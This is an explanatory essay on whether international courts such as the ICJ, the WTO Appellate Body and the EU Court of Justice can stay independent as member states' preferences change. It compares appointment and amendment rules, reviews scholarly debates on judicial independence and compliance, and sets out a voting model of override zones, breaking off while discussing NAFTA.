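# Can international courts stay independent after the states that created them change their preferences?

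## What does it mean for an international court to be independent of the states that created it?

An international court is a body of judges that states set up by treaty to decide legal disputes. The International Court of Justice in The Hague hears cases between states on any question of international law. Other courts hear a narrower range of cases. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints that a government has violated the rights in one treaty, and the International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues (2019), in *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication*, compared 24 international courts, nearly all of the ones with fixed-term judges that operated at some point between 1945 and 2010.

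With few exceptions, the governments that may lose cases before an international court also choose its judges, pay for it and can rewrite the treaty that established it. A government that supported the court when it signed the treaty may oppose it twenty years later, and its successor may never have supported it.

All 24 are standing courts, meaning permanent bodies whose judges are in post before a dispute arises. By contrast, the parties to a dispute form an arbitral tribunal for that one case, typically choosing its members and paying its costs, and it dissolves when the case ends. An arbitrator who wants more work therefore needs the same party, or one like it, to choose her again. Larsson and colleagues judge that this ties her more closely to the parties than a renewable term ties a judge. The distinction is not absolute, because the Statute of the International Court of Justice lets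 a state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench choose a judge to sit in its case.

A court has compulsory jurisdiction over a state when the state has consented in advance and in general terms, so that the court can hear a case against it without its consent to that particular case. Under the Caribbean Community's *Agreement Establishing the Caribbean Court of Justice*, a state accepts compulsory jurisdiction over disputes about the Community's treaty by joining. By contrast, a state can belong to the International Court of Justice for decades without accepting compulsory jurisdiction. It can also file a declaration accepting it for a limited time, and only towards states that have accepted the same obligation. A government that no longer wants to be bound can let its declaration lapse without leaving the court.

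### Independence on paper and in practice

Independence here means that judges can decide on law and facts without regard to what governments could do to them or to the court. *International Judicial Independence* (Voeten 2011) similarly defines it as the institutional and other factors that allow judges autonomy from the preferences of other political actors when they issue opinions. The paper treats how judges use that autonomy as a separate question. The distinction is useful because a judge who is free to rule against a government may still think the government is right.

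Formal independence is the protection written into a court's statute. At the International Court of Justice, judges can dismiss a colleague only if all the others agree, and the UN General Assembly cannot lower a judge's salary during her term. But Larsson and colleagues report that at the Economic Court of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the state that appointed a judge can remove that judge on its own.

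Actual independence depends on how judges decide cases when a government would object to the ruling. It can be weaker or stronger than formal independence. A judge with a single, non-renewable term doesn't have to seek reappointment, but unless she plans to retire she will need another job, and her home government's support may help her get it. Judges with short renewable terms, on the other hand, sometimes rule against powerful states.

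Judicial independence is very hard to observe. *Measuring judicial independence in international law* attributes part of the difficulty to ambiguous proxies, the observable things researchers measure in place of independence itself. For example, in 1979 the European Court of Justice, now part of the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in *Cassis de Dijon* that Germany could not keep out a French liqueur because it was too weak to meet German rules on alcohol content. *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power* (Alter 2006) recounts how scholars drew opposite lessons from the ruling. Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast thought the court was being cautious, because Germany was powerful and had a long-term interest in open markets. Alter and Sophie Meunier answered that the German government had argued for the opposite outcome and lost, and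 that a country with strict standards would want either equally strict European ones or the right to impose its own on imports.

Asking Germany would not settle the matter, because governments may speak strategically both in court and afterwards. Bernadette Kilroy ran a more systematic test and found that the European court responded more to the threat that states would disobey it than to the threat that they would sanction it. Mark Pollack objected that she could not rule out a simpler explanation, that the judges were applying the law. A low rate of rulings against powerful states is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that judges fear them.

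Independence is different from compliance, which is whether governments do what the court orders. An independent court can be ignored. Larsson and colleagues give the example of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judges commonly show little deference to the governments before them and which struggles with low compliance. A court can also be obeyed without being independent, because governments find it easy to comply with rulings that require only what they were already willing to do. In the published version of his chapter, *International Judicial Independence* (2013), Voeten notes that international courts had issued more than thirty thousand binding judgments, but that even with perfect compliance these would change little if the judges were merely "diplomats in robes".

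### Many states, one principal

Political scientists often describe states and courts in terms that economists also use, as a principal that hands over a task and an agent that performs it. Alter applies this to international courts by treating the member states together as a "collective principal" and the treaty as a contract of delegation that they can revoke. In this vocabulary, re-contracting means that the states use their powers to change the court's judges, mandate, budget or governing law after it has begun work.

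A single employer can dismiss an employee whose work he dislikes, but forty governments with collective control over a court have to agree first. They will rarely all dislike the same ruling, because a controversial interpretation usually gives some of them a victory they could not have won in negotiations. A court can therefore displease most of its members and remain safe, but displeasing even one can put it in serious trouble if the rules require that state's agreement for something the court needs.

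The preferences of a treaty's members also change when new governments take office, new states join or power shifts between members. This is called coalitional drift.

The most familiar of these is a change of government. An election or a coup can bring to power people who would never have signed the treaty, but the state remains bound by it. The new government may want different judges, a smaller budget or no court at all, and it now casts the country's vote on each of those questions.

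Enlargement can give a court's opponents enough votes to amend its statute, even if no founding government changes its mind. Suppose that fifteen states create a court and that two-thirds of the members can amend its statute. Five founders dislike a line of rulings, but they cannot get the ten votes they need to amend it. Fifteen more states then join, all of them opposed to the same rulings. An amendment now needs twenty votes out of thirty, which the five founders and the new members have between them. The ten founders who support the court can no longer block it.

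Power can also shift among member states when their number stays the same. A state that expected to bring most of the cases may end up defending them, or a rising state may resent privileges that older powers wrote into the treaty. By tradition each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has had a judge on the International Court of Justice, but in 2017 Christopher Greenwood of the United Kingdom failed to win another term. One election is weak evidence that the balance of power has changed, but it does show that a state can lose an informal privilege and keep a formal one, since the UN Charter still requires all five states to ratify any amendment.

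### What governments can do to a court

A government that dislikes a court's rulings has eight main means of control, some of which work only if other governments join in:

- Governments can overrule the court through an override, which is a change of the law, or a binding interpretation by the member states, that displaces the court's reading.
- They can choose judges whose views they prefer and refuse another term to judges whose rulings they disliked.
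- They can leave seats empty until too few judges remain to hear a case.
- They can cut the court's money, or hold it flat while the caseload grows.
- They can narrow its jurisdiction by taking a subject, a type of claimant or a particular state out of its reach.
- A state can leave the treaty, which at the International Criminal Court takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives notice.
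- A state can disobey, either by ignoring a judgment or by withholding the cooperation that a trial requires.
- A state can punish individual judges, by seeking their removal where the statute gives governments a say or by acting against them under its own law.

Member states usually have to act collectively to override the court, change its bench or narrow its jurisdiction, so these actions count as re-contracting. A state can leave or disobey without anyone else's agreement. Keeping seats empty falls between the two, because filling a seat is a collective decision, but any one member can block it where every member must agree.

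Control over funding is mixed too, because members approve a budget together but each decides whether to pay its own share. To deter nonpayment, the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, suspends a state's vote when its arrears reach two full years of contributions. The suspension applies in the Assembly of States Parties, the members' governing body, unless the Assembly excuses the state. States play a central part in approving the budgets of 23 of the 24 courts in the survey by Larsson and colleagues. The exception is the Caribbean Court of Justice, which is funded by the income from a trust fund that began with $100 million.

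Scholars disagree about how effective these powers are. Voeten reports in the 2013 chapter that most scholars accept that international judges have some autonomy within a limited sphere, but disagree about how wide that sphere is and who sets its limits. Some think states control judges so weakly that a court is better described as a trustee, a delegate chosen for its own reputation and judgment. Alter argues that re-contracting gives states little political leverage over judges. Larsson and colleagues are more inclined to think judges anticipate what governments might do and adjust in advance, in which case a power could influence their decisions even if no government uses it.

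### Seven courts compared

The rules vary widely from court to court. The SADC Tribunal in the table is the Southern African Development Community's original court, which no longer sits.

| Court | Who selects the judges | By what vote | Term | Renewable? | Vote to amend the statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | UN General Assembly and Security Council | Absolute majority in each, with no veto | 9 years | Yes | Two-thirds of the General Assembly, then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council |
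| EU Court of Justice | Member governments | Consensus | 6 years | Yes | All member states for the treaties; ordinary EU legislation for much of the statute |
| European Court of Human Rights | Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, from three candidates named by each state | Majority of votes cast | 9 years | No | Ratification by all member states |
| WTO Appellate Body | WTO members | Consensus | 4 years | Once | Consensus |
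| International Criminal Court | Assembly of States Parties | Two-thirds of those present and voting | 9 years | No | Two-thirds of states parties for terms of office and removal; ratification by seven-eighths for most other rules |
| SADC Tribunal | Heads of state or government | Consensus | 5 years | Once | Three-quarters of heads of state or government |
| Caribbean Court of Justice | An independent commission; governments choose the President | Majority of the commission; three-quarters of governments for the President | To age 72; 7 years at most for the President | No | Agreement of the contracting parties |

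States appoint judges directly or elect them by consensus at twelve of the 24 courts that Larsson and colleagues compared, by majority vote at seven and by a supermajority at four. The average term is six years, and sixteen of the courts expressly allow reappointment. The possibility of reappointment gives judges a reason to care what governments think of their rulings, but how much it changes their votes is an empirical question.

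An international court's rules can give a state very different powers over choosing judges and amending the court's statute. At the International Court of Justice, a permanent member of the Security Council can block any amendment by refusing to ratify it, but it has no veto in the election of judges. The United Kingdom could therefore lose its judge and still be able to block amendments to the Statute.

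A single statute may also protect some of its own provisions better than others. Under the Rome Statute, two-thirds of the states parties can change certain institutional rules, including the length of a judge's term, the ban on re-election and the procedure for removal, and the change binds every member six months later without ratification. Changing the two-thirds vote needed to elect a judge requires ratification by seven-eighths of the members. Amendments to the list of crimes bind only the states that accept them. A coalition that wanted to weaken the judges could therefore change the rules protecting their tenure more easily than the rule for electing them.

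The Caribbean Court goes furthest in taking appointments away from governments. Its commission has eleven members, including nominees of bar associations, law faculties and civil society, and CARICOM's agreement forbids them to take instructions from anyone outside the commission. Governments' one remaining way to influence appointments is to choose the court's President, which they do on the commission's recommendation. The President chairs the commission, which appoints the other judges.

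The same voting rule can lead to different outcomes. EU governments formally appoint judges by consensus, but in practice each accepts the others' nominees. In the WTO and in SADC, a single member used the consensus requirement to block appointments. Much then depends on the default rule, which determines what happens to the court when its members fail to agree. If an election to the International Court of Justice fails, the sitting judge stays in office until someone fills the seat.

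## Why would governments create a court that their successors cannot control?

The usual explanation is that a government's promise is more credible to others if the government cannot direct the judge who interprets it. Governments write the rules on appointments, terms of office and amendment, so every rule that protects a judge limits what they and their successors can do later. They have accepted such limits many times. Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, counted seven permanent international courts in 1985 and 26 when she wrote.

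### Promises that outlast a government

Suppose two countries agree to open their markets to each other. Firms in the first country must build factories before they can export to the second. They gain 10 if the market stays open and lose 20 if a later government closes it, so they will build only if they think the market has more than a two-in-three chance of staying open.

The second country's government wants an open market, but there is an even chance that a party opposed to the treaty will win the next election. If that party could direct the judge who decides whether a new tariff breaks the treaty, the market would have a one in two chance of staying open, and the firms wouldn't build. If instead no government can direct the judge, and four times out of five the prospect of losing in court would stop the hostile party from closing the market, the chance rises to nine in ten and the firms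 build. The present government gives up very little, because it never meant to close the market and the court mostly constrains its opponents.

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist on whose work Alter draws, argues that a government delegating to save time and effort should choose someone loyal and keep control. If it delegates to make a promise credible, it should choose someone whose values visibly differ from its own and then leave that person alone. Majone wrote that a delegate who has to follow the politician's directions "could not possibly enhance the commitment". He calls delegation for credibility "fiduciary", after the duty a trustee owes a beneficiary.

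An international court has no police, so a hostile government could lose a case over a tariff and keep the tariff. Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, argue that an independent court still helps because it makes it more likely that someone will detect a breach and call it one. The government at fault loses money and reputation in the short term, but the treaty becomes more valuable to every member, including that government. Helfer and Slaughter expect the benefit to be greatest where a treaty demands large changes in behaviour, protects a resource that members share, or gives rights to private people.

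A government may also want to distance itself from a decision. In the early 1980s the United States and Canada asked the International Court of Justice to draw their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine. Any line would anger fishermen, and Alter suggests that both governments preferred them to be angry at the judges. That works only if the fishermen believe the judges chose the line themselves.

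Founders who put a court beyond their successors' control also lose control of it themselves. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described this problem in 1989 for legislatures and the agencies they set up. Legislators who pass a law worry that the agency will depart from what they wanted. They also worry about coalitional drift, in which later majorities in the legislature want something different. Short terms and easy amendment let legislators correct the agency, but a later majority inherits the same powers. Making the agency hard to change protects it from that majority, but also makes it harder for the legislators who created it to correct.

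The same trade-off applies to a court. If a majority of members can refuse a judge another term, that power belongs to whichever majority exists when the term ends. The founders could reserve powers for particular states by name, as the UN Charter does for the five permanent members of the Security Council, but those powers also pass to whoever governs the state next. How much a founding government should insulate its judges therefore depends on whether it fears the judges or its successors more. A party that expects to govern for twenty years has less reason to protect its judges than one that expects to lose the next election.

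### The case for judges who depend on the parties

In *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, Posner and Yoo (2005) think governments should be much more afraid of the judges. They argue that tribunals work best when the judges depend on the states in the dispute, starting from what two states want from a tribunal.

One of their examples is the border between the United States and Mexico, part of which followed the Rio Grande. Under the two countries' treaties, the border moved with the river if the current gradually wore away the bank, and stayed where it was if the river jumped to a new channel. A flood in 1864 left the river in a different place, and nobody had good records of where it had been before. Each state could hire its own experts, but each had a reason to hide evidence that helped the other. A neutral outsider could hear both sides and tell them what the treaties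 required.

The losing state will accept the ruling if it loses less by complying than it expects to gain from using tribunals again. It expects to gain from them only if they are neutral, and according to Posner and Yoo, dependence on the states makes an arbitrator neutral. She can work for either state again only if both agree, so she would lose future cases by favouring one of them.

A judge with a fixed term on a court with compulsory jurisdiction doesn't need the approval of either state in a dispute. She may follow her own moral or political convictions, or develop the law for the benefit of states outside the dispute. Citizens can tolerate this at home, where the police enforce judgments and a legislature can change the law after a bad ruling. There is no international police force or legislature to do this, so Posner and Yoo expect governments that dislike a ruling to disobey it or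 stop using the court.

The Rio Grande arbitration does not fit this theory well. In 1911 the arbitrators divided the disputed land, and the United States refused the award, claiming that the arbitrators had ignored their instructions. One refusal is weak evidence against the theory, but judges who depend on the parties can evidently still issue a ruling that one of them rejects.

### Scoring the tribunals

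To test the theory, Posner and Yoo gave each tribunal a score for independence from 0 to 5. A tribunal earns one point for each of the following:

- it has compulsory jurisdiction;
- a state in the dispute has no right to a judge of its own nationality;
- the tribunal is a permanent body;
- its judges serve fixed terms;
- other states may intervene in a case.

The score leaves out who chooses the judges, who pays them and whether they can win another term. The WTO's Appellate Body gets a perfect 5, even though a single government could block an appointment to it.

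They then judged each tribunal's effectiveness, mainly by how often states obeyed it and used it. GATT in the table is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whose panels heard trade disputes until the WTO replaced them in 1995. A government could block a GATT panel's report against it, but under the WTO it can do so only if every member agrees, including the state that won.

| Tribunal | Independence score | Full compliance | Cases per member per year | Effectiveness, as Posner and Yoo rate it |
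|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration for a single dispute | 0 | 44–94% | 0.15 | High |
| GATT panels | 0 | 38% | 0.05 | High |
| International Court of Justice, cases under a treaty clause or special agreement | 2 | 72% | 0.017 | High |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% | 0.06 | Low |
| International Court of Justice, compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 40% | 0.008 | Low |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% | 17 | High, but excluded |
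| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% | Not given | High, but excluded |
| WTO | 5 | 66% | 0.28 | High, but set aside |

They also rated two older bodies as ineffective. The Permanent Court of International Justice, which preceded the International Court of Justice, scores 3, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which is really a list of available arbitrators, scores 0.

The table appears to contradict the theory, since three of the four tribunals that score 4 or 5 rate as effective. Posner and Yoo discount all three. They say the two European courts resemble domestic courts, because Europe is a political community whose institutions can enforce judgments and correct mistakes, and that the WTO has done no better than GATT did in its last years. They also leave out the Permanent Court of Arbitration, because it added nothing to the arbitration that states could already arrange for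 themselves.

They draw a weak thesis and a strong one from what remains. The weak thesis is that there is no evidence that independent tribunals are more effective. The strong thesis is that independence makes tribunals less effective.

### How much the figures can bear

Each of the four exclusions removes a counterexample to the strong thesis. The only highly independent tribunal left is the International Court of Justice in its compulsory cases, with a compliance rate of 40%. That rate comes from a count by Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, who knew the outcome of only ten of the thirty cases. States complied in four of those ten. Depending on what happened in the other twenty, the true rate could be anywhere from 13% to 80%.

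The court's higher compliance rate in its other cases has a similar weakness as evidence. States complied in 12 of the 14 cases with known outcomes that both sides had agreed to submit, which fits the theory. But two governments that go to court together probably both want the dispute settled, and they may submit only easy disputes. Posner and Yoo acknowledge this in a note. Helfer and Slaughter cite a later review by Colter Paulson of 14 judgments in cases filed since 1987. He found full compliance in nine and partial compliance in the other five, and no link between compliance and whether both sides had agreed to submit the case.

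The figures for GATT and the WTO measure something different from the rest of the column. They match the share of complaints that ended in a full concession, which was 38% under GATT between 1980 and 1994 (87 of 226) and 66% under the WTO up to 2000 (102 of 154). Many of those complaints were settled before any ruling. Elsewhere in the article, Posner and Yoo report that after a ruling for the complaining state, GATT defendants complied fully in 54% of 68 cases between 1980 and 1994, and WTO defendants in 73% of 41 cases between 1995 and 2000. The WTO's rate is higher on both measures, though the difference after rulings is not statistically significant.

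The ratings are also open to question. GATT, with a compliance rate of 38%, is rated effective, while the International Court of Justice, with 40%, is not. States used GATT more than the International Court of Justice, but they used the Inter-American Court slightly more than GATT, and it is rated ineffective. The Inter-American Court's compliance rate is very low, at about 5% according to the article's text. But that court often orders governments to prosecute their own officials or change their laws, which is much harder than paying compensation. States paid compensation in full in 23.6% of its cases.

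Helfer and Slaughter think this is a general problem with using compliance to measure effectiveness, because a court with demanding rules may change states' behavior a great deal even though they often fall short. They make a related point about the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which Posner and Yoo present as a successful dependent tribunal. It resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims and awarded American claimants more than $2 billion, but the money was already in a foreign bank with instructions to pay, so we can learn little about the judges from compliance with their awards.

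The comparison between GATT and the WTO depends heavily on the years chosen. GATT received 9.2 complaints a year over its whole existence, and the WTO received 34.7 a year up to 2003. Posner and Yoo prefer to compare the WTO with GATT in 1989–1994, when it received 21.2 a year. They then divide these figures by the number of pairs of members that could have had a dispute, which gives rates of 0.0042 for the WTO and 0.0039 for GATT, too close to distinguish. This adjustment has a sensible basis, since the WTO has more members and covers more kinds of trade.

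However, in 1989 GATT's members gave up the power to block the creation of a panel, so the chosen years cover the period when GATT most resembled a court. Posner and Yoo reply that the losing government could still block the panel's report. Yet they cite Eric Reinhardt's finding that the probability of a dispute more than tripled after the 1989 reforms. By their own measure of usage, the system seems to have become more effective when governments lost some control over it.

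Other trade evidence is more favorable to them. Chad Bown looked at whether a country's imports rose after a dispute over its trade barriers, and found no sign that WTO procedures worked better than GATT's. The outcome depended on whether the complaining state could retaliate.

Courts are also hard to compare when governments choose which disputes to bring. If everyone expects a court to be effective, governments will settle the easy disputes in advance, and the judges will see only the bitter ones, where rulings fail more often in practice. An unpredictable court may attract more cases because neither side can guess the result. Posner and Yoo acknowledge that this selection may rule out any causal conclusion, leaving only their weak thesis. That seems right, but the weak thesis is also compatible with independence doing some good, because the data cannot show that dependence helps either.

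### Independence within limits

Helfer and Slaughter also object that governments don't behave as the theory predicts. They list fifteen international courts that Posner and Yoo left out. Thirteen of these are permanent, with compulsory jurisdiction and fixed terms for judges. More than 80% of all international court cases up to 2002 dated from the previous thirteen years. Governments would be unlikely to create so many independent courts, and use them so much, if those courts were bad for them.

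This is good but limited evidence that governments see some benefit in such courts. Helfer and Slaughter accept that a new court may turn out to be useless. Posner and Yoo suggest that politicians create courts in moments of optimism after a great conflict, such as the end of the Cold War, and that the optimism fades. Governments also often keep control when a treaty lets them choose. In 1947, 60% of UN members accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but only about a third did by the time Posner and Yoo were debating Helfer and Slaughter.

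In Helfer and Slaughter's theory of "constrained independence", governments set up formally independent courts to make their commitments credible, then rely on subtler limits to stop judges from going too far. Some limits are structural, such as the court's budget and the discretion the treaty leaves. Others are political, and the rest come from the legal profession, because judges want other judges and lawyers to respect their reasoning. Helfer and Slaughter draw a comparison with US federal judges, who have jobs for life but still care about their colleagues, their reputations and their chances of promotion.

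Ginsburg, who helped compile the compliance figures, had a similar idea, which he called "bounded discretion". He accepts that international judges make law when they interpret an unclear treaty. But he argues that they limit what they attempt because they know that governments can ignore a ruling, leave the treaty or rewrite it. An independent court is therefore less risky for a founding government than Posner and Yoo suggest.

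Horn and Shepsle's trade-off remains a problem, because if the founders can cut a court's budget when its judges overreach, a later coalition can cut it when the judges enforce the founders' bargain. The more effectively governments can limit the court, the less the founders' promise is worth to firms deciding whether to build a factory. Professional norms largely avoid this problem because they restrain a judge without giving any government a new power over her. How far governments can rely on independent courts may therefore depend on how much judges care about their professional reputations.

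### Judges as trustees

Alter argues that judges are trustees, though most writing on delegation treats them as agents. Governments choose a trustee for her reputation and judgment, and they ask her to act for a beneficiary other than themselves. For an international court, the beneficiary is roughly the public that the law is supposed to serve. Governments and judges both have to persuade this public that they are behaving properly.

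A government that wants to reverse a ruling has to win over member states that gained from it. To punish the judges as well, it has to convince those states that the judges exceeded their powers. A judge who believes she applied the law correctly may prefer punishment to the embarrassment of giving in to a threat. Threatening judges can also backfire with the public if the ruling looks reasonable.

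Appointments are a partial exception, because they let governments pick people whose approach to law they like. But each country usually nominates its own candidates, and Alter concludes that no state or organised group can control the whole process. Governments could in principle abolish a court, but they would lose the parts they value along with the parts they resent, and Alter considered that option "off the table".

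Governments mostly try to influence the court through argument. In court, they claim that a certain reading is bad law or that no government could carry it out at home, and judges listen because they want states to comply. After losing, a government may say that the judges invented the rule or weren't neutral. Having helped create the court gives it no special advantage in that debate, while the judges decide which questions matter and who wins.

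Alter tests this on two cases in which judges ruled against the United States despite strong opposition. Trade law lets a country restrict imports in an emergency. An old GATT article required the emergency to result from unforeseen developments, but the newer WTO agreement on such restrictions did not mention this requirement. The Appellate Body held that it still applied, and in 2001 ruled against American restrictions on lamb from Australia and New Zealand. Critics in Washington accused the Appellate Body of inventing obligations. The United States nevertheless removed the restrictions nine months early, and WTO members did not replace the judges, cut their budget or change the rule.

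The other case went worse for the court. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for supporting rebels and mining its harbours. The judges unanimously ordered the United States to stop the mining. Washington then boycotted the rest of the case and withdrew its general acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction. When the court ruled against the United States in 1986, Washington ignored the judgment.

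Alter still counts this as evidence of influence. Congress voted against aid to the rebels for the first time fifteen days after the 1984 order, according to Paul Reichler, who organised Nicaragua's legal team and so had a stake in the story. The court also issued 2.2 rulings a year over the next twenty years, up from 1.3 before. Eric Posner counts the American withdrawal as a sanction, and points out that the great powers used the court less over time. He has a point about the withdrawal, because the United States, the most powerful state, could put itself largely out of the court's reach without anyone else's consent. But this evidently didn't deter the judges, who later accepted jurisdiction in a case that Iran brought against the United States.

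Alter chose her two cases because the judges stood firm, so, as she recognises, they can show that threats sometimes fail but not how often. She also argues that no evidence could disprove the rival theory. Scholars have called the European Court of Justice controlled because its judges need reappointment, and autonomous because changing European rules takes unanimity. If judges never anger governments, one can always say that the judges are censoring themselves.

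Her own theory could become just as hard to disprove, since its supporters could say that a judge who defies a threat is acting as a trustee and that one who gives way was perhaps persuaded by a good argument. It helps to separate the claim that governments can rarely carry out their threats from the claim that threats rarely change rulings.

Later events have counted against the claim that governments can rarely carry out measures against a court. The blockade of WTO appointments showed that one state can disable a court on its own if filling a seat requires consensus. In southern Africa, governments agreed to suspend a court after it ruled against one of them. A single case like this is consistent with the claim that this rarely happens, but repeated cases would contradict it.

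Neither event shows that threats change rulings. If anything, when judges lose their court because they ruled against a government, it suggests that they were not deterred. The strongest evidence against Alter's theory would be a court that starts ruling differently after a credible threat, even though the law and the arguments are the same.

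## When can member states overrule a court's interpretation?

A threat to overrule a court is credible only if enough governments would vote for the same replacement. Such agreement can be hard to reach because governments that dislike a ruling may dislike it for opposite reasons. Political scientists use a simple voting model to work out which rulings governments could replace.

### Nine states and one ruling

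Suppose a treaty lets governments restrict imports "where necessary", and judges have to decide how much that allows. The possible readings can be placed on a scale from 1, which allows almost any restriction, to 9, which forbids nearly all of them. Nine states each have a different favourite reading, one at each whole number from 1 to 9, and prefer readings closer to their favourite. The judges rule at 3.

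States 4 to 9 all want a stricter reading. If an override takes seven votes, these six are one vote short, and the ruling stands even though two-thirds of the members want to change it in the same direction. If an override takes six votes, they overturn the ruling.

The same reasoning works for any number of states. Let n be the number of states, let p(1) to p(n) be their favourites in ascending order, and let q be the number of votes an override takes, where q is more than half of n. Governments can move a ruling up only if at least q of them have favourites above it. They can't do that if n − q + 1 or more favourites lie at or below the ruling, which means that the ruling is no lower than p(n − q + 1). Counting from the other end, they can't move it down if it is no higher than p(q). A ruling r therefore survives if:

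p(n − q + 1) ≤ r ≤ p(q)

A court's zone of discretion is the set of rulings that no coalition large enough to override would agree to replace. For example, nine states might have preferred rulings at points 1 through 9 on a scale. If an override takes seven votes, the zone runs from 3 to 7. If it takes six, the zone runs from 4 to 6, and under simple majority it shrinks to 5, the median state's preferred ruling.

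Tsebelis and Garrett (2001), in *Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the EU*, model seven governments, numbered from 1 (least keen on European integration) to 7 (most keen). If overruling the court requires unanimity, any ruling from 1 to 7 is safe. If it requires five of the seven governments, which is their approximation of the EU's qualified majority voting, only rulings from 3 to 5 are safe. Scholars commonly assume that the European Court of Justice wants more integration than any government does. If so, its judges would rule just short of 7 under unanimity and at about 5 under qualified majority.

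States that override a ruling don't have to restore the earlier law. In the nine-state example with a six-vote rule, the coalition needs the state at 4, which prefers anything between 3 and 5 to the current ruling. The other five could therefore push the law almost to 5. Judges who wanted a lenient reading would have done better to rule at 4, which no six states would have agreed to replace. The model predicts that judges will foresee this and adjust their rulings, but it doesn't show whether they actually do.

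### After an election

If elections then move the states at 2 and 3 to 7 and 8, eight of the nine states will want a stricter reading than the judges gave. The seven-vote rule will no longer protect the ruling at 3, even though neither the judges nor the treaty has changed. An eight-vote rule wouldn't protect it either, but a unanimity rule would, as long as the state at 1 votes against overruling the court.

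| Votes needed | Rulings that survive before the elections | Rulings that survive afterwards | States needed to block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 only | 7 only | 5 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 8 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 1 |

The last column gives the size of the blocking coalition, the smallest number of states that can stop a decision (n − q + 1). A small blocking coalition helps the court when governments want to overrule it, but hurts the court when it needs governments to act, such as to fill a vacant seat or approve a budget. Under unanimity, the state at 1 can protect every ruling it likes, but any state can also leave the bench empty by blocking appointments, as the United States did at the WTO.

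Founders can avoid some of this by using different voting rules for different decisions. At the International Court of Justice, for example, electing a judge is much easier than amending the Statute.

### The joint-decision trap

If the judges had ruled at 4.5 in the example with the original nine states, every government would be dissatisfied. Four would want a more lenient reading and five a stricter one, so no replacement could win seven votes. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this kind of situation a "joint-decision trap". Alter applies the term to international courts, where few governments may like the current interpretation but they can't agree on another.

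She traces the trap to the way states share power in international organisations. Voting rules often let a few powerful states block the majority and a large group of weak states block the powerful ones. Governments could make it easier to correct judges by lowering the voting threshold, but each would give up some of its own power to block decisions.

In the WTO, for example, representatives of 55 members raised concerns 70 times in about ten years about judges making law, according to work by Richard Steinberg that Alter cites. Steinberg still thought the proposed reforms were politically untenable.

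One of these disputes began when the Appellate Body, in a case about a French ban on asbestos, announced that it would accept written arguments from campaign groups, companies and professional societies. Developing countries objected because most groups with the money to file such arguments came from rich countries. According to *Bounded Discretion in International Judicial Lawmaking* (Ginsburg 2005), the WTO's General Council, where all members sit, in effect tried to overrule the Appellate Body. Alter reports that the ruling still stood, largely because the United States and Europe were happy with it.

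So we can't treat a government's failure to overrule a court as approval. In the nine-state example, a ruling survived even though two-thirds of the members opposed it. Brian Marks showed in a formal model that legislators may leave a ruling in place even when a majority opposes it and a majority vote would be enough to change it.

### How far to trust the model

The nine-state example has only one dimension, but real disputes often have several. A ruling on pensions may settle both which workers can claim and how far back their claims go. A government that likes the ruling on one point might accept a replacement that gives it more on the other, so new coalitions can form.

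Schofield, Grofman and Feld show in *The Core and the Stability of Group Choice in Spatial Voting Games* that when voters decide by simple majority on more than one dimension, an outcome that no majority would replace exists only if their preferences are unusually symmetrical. With certain larger majorities, however, at least one stable outcome must exist. A high threshold can therefore still protect some rulings in a dispute with several dimensions, but we can't use the simple formula to identify them.

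The model also assumes that judges know what every government wants. If they did and always tried to avoid being overruled, there would be no overrides. An override therefore means that the judges were wrong about what the governments wanted or were willing to risk being overruled.

Tsebelis and Garrett also assume that governments can easily monitor the court and pass new legislation. They recognise that this is unrealistic for treaties, because calling a conference to revise one takes time and money. A ruling slightly outside the zone may therefore survive because changing it isn't worth the effort.

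Governments can also bargain across issues or settle a dispute without overturning the ruling. *The European Court of Justice, National Governments, and Legal Integration* (Garrett, Kelemen and Schulz 1998) describes how France kept restricting sheep meat imports after the European court ruled against it in 1979. France had little hope of reversing the ruling by treaty, because that required unanimity and British farmers wanted to sell their sheep meat in France. But in May 1980 the governments set up the common European market organisation for sheep meat that France had been waiting for. This gave France much of what it wanted and left the ruling in place.

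### Three sets of rules

In the EU, how hard it is for member states to overrule the court depends on which kind of law it was interpreting. Changing a treaty requires every government to agree and every country to ratify the change. Changing ordinary EU legislation, such as a directive, usually requires a qualified majority of governments and a majority in the European Parliament. Tsebelis and Garrett therefore expect the court to have more freedom when it interprets a treaty.

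Olof Larsson's *Political and constitutional overrides* (2020) cites a count in which 66% of the court's cases involve no treaty interpretation, so in principle most rulings are open to the easier route. But other scholars think even this route is hard. Alec Stone Sweet called the court's zone of discretion "close to unlimited", because some government or the Parliament can usually block a change. For example, the Parliament blocked a proposed override of *Jaeger*, a ruling on working time.

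Governments don't always follow the written voting rule. The EU's founding treaty provided for qualified majority voting from 1966, but under an understanding known as the Luxembourg compromise, governments in effect kept unanimity for another twenty years. During that period, judges had the wide zone of discretion that comes with unanimity.

The WTO's General Council and its highest body, the Ministerial Conference, can adopt a binding interpretation of the WTO agreements by a three-quarters vote, but Ginsburg notes that in practice members insist on consensus. With 160 members, the three-quarters rule would require 120 votes, so it would take 41 states to block an interpretation, whereas a single state can block one under consensus.

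The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), between the United States, Canada and Mexico, made overrides much easier. It let foreign investors bring claims against the three governments before arbitral tribunals, and it required the governments to give those investors "fair and equitable treatment". Some early tribunals suggested that this standard required more than general international law does. The governments worried that arbitrators would award damages whenever they thought a government had acted unfairly.

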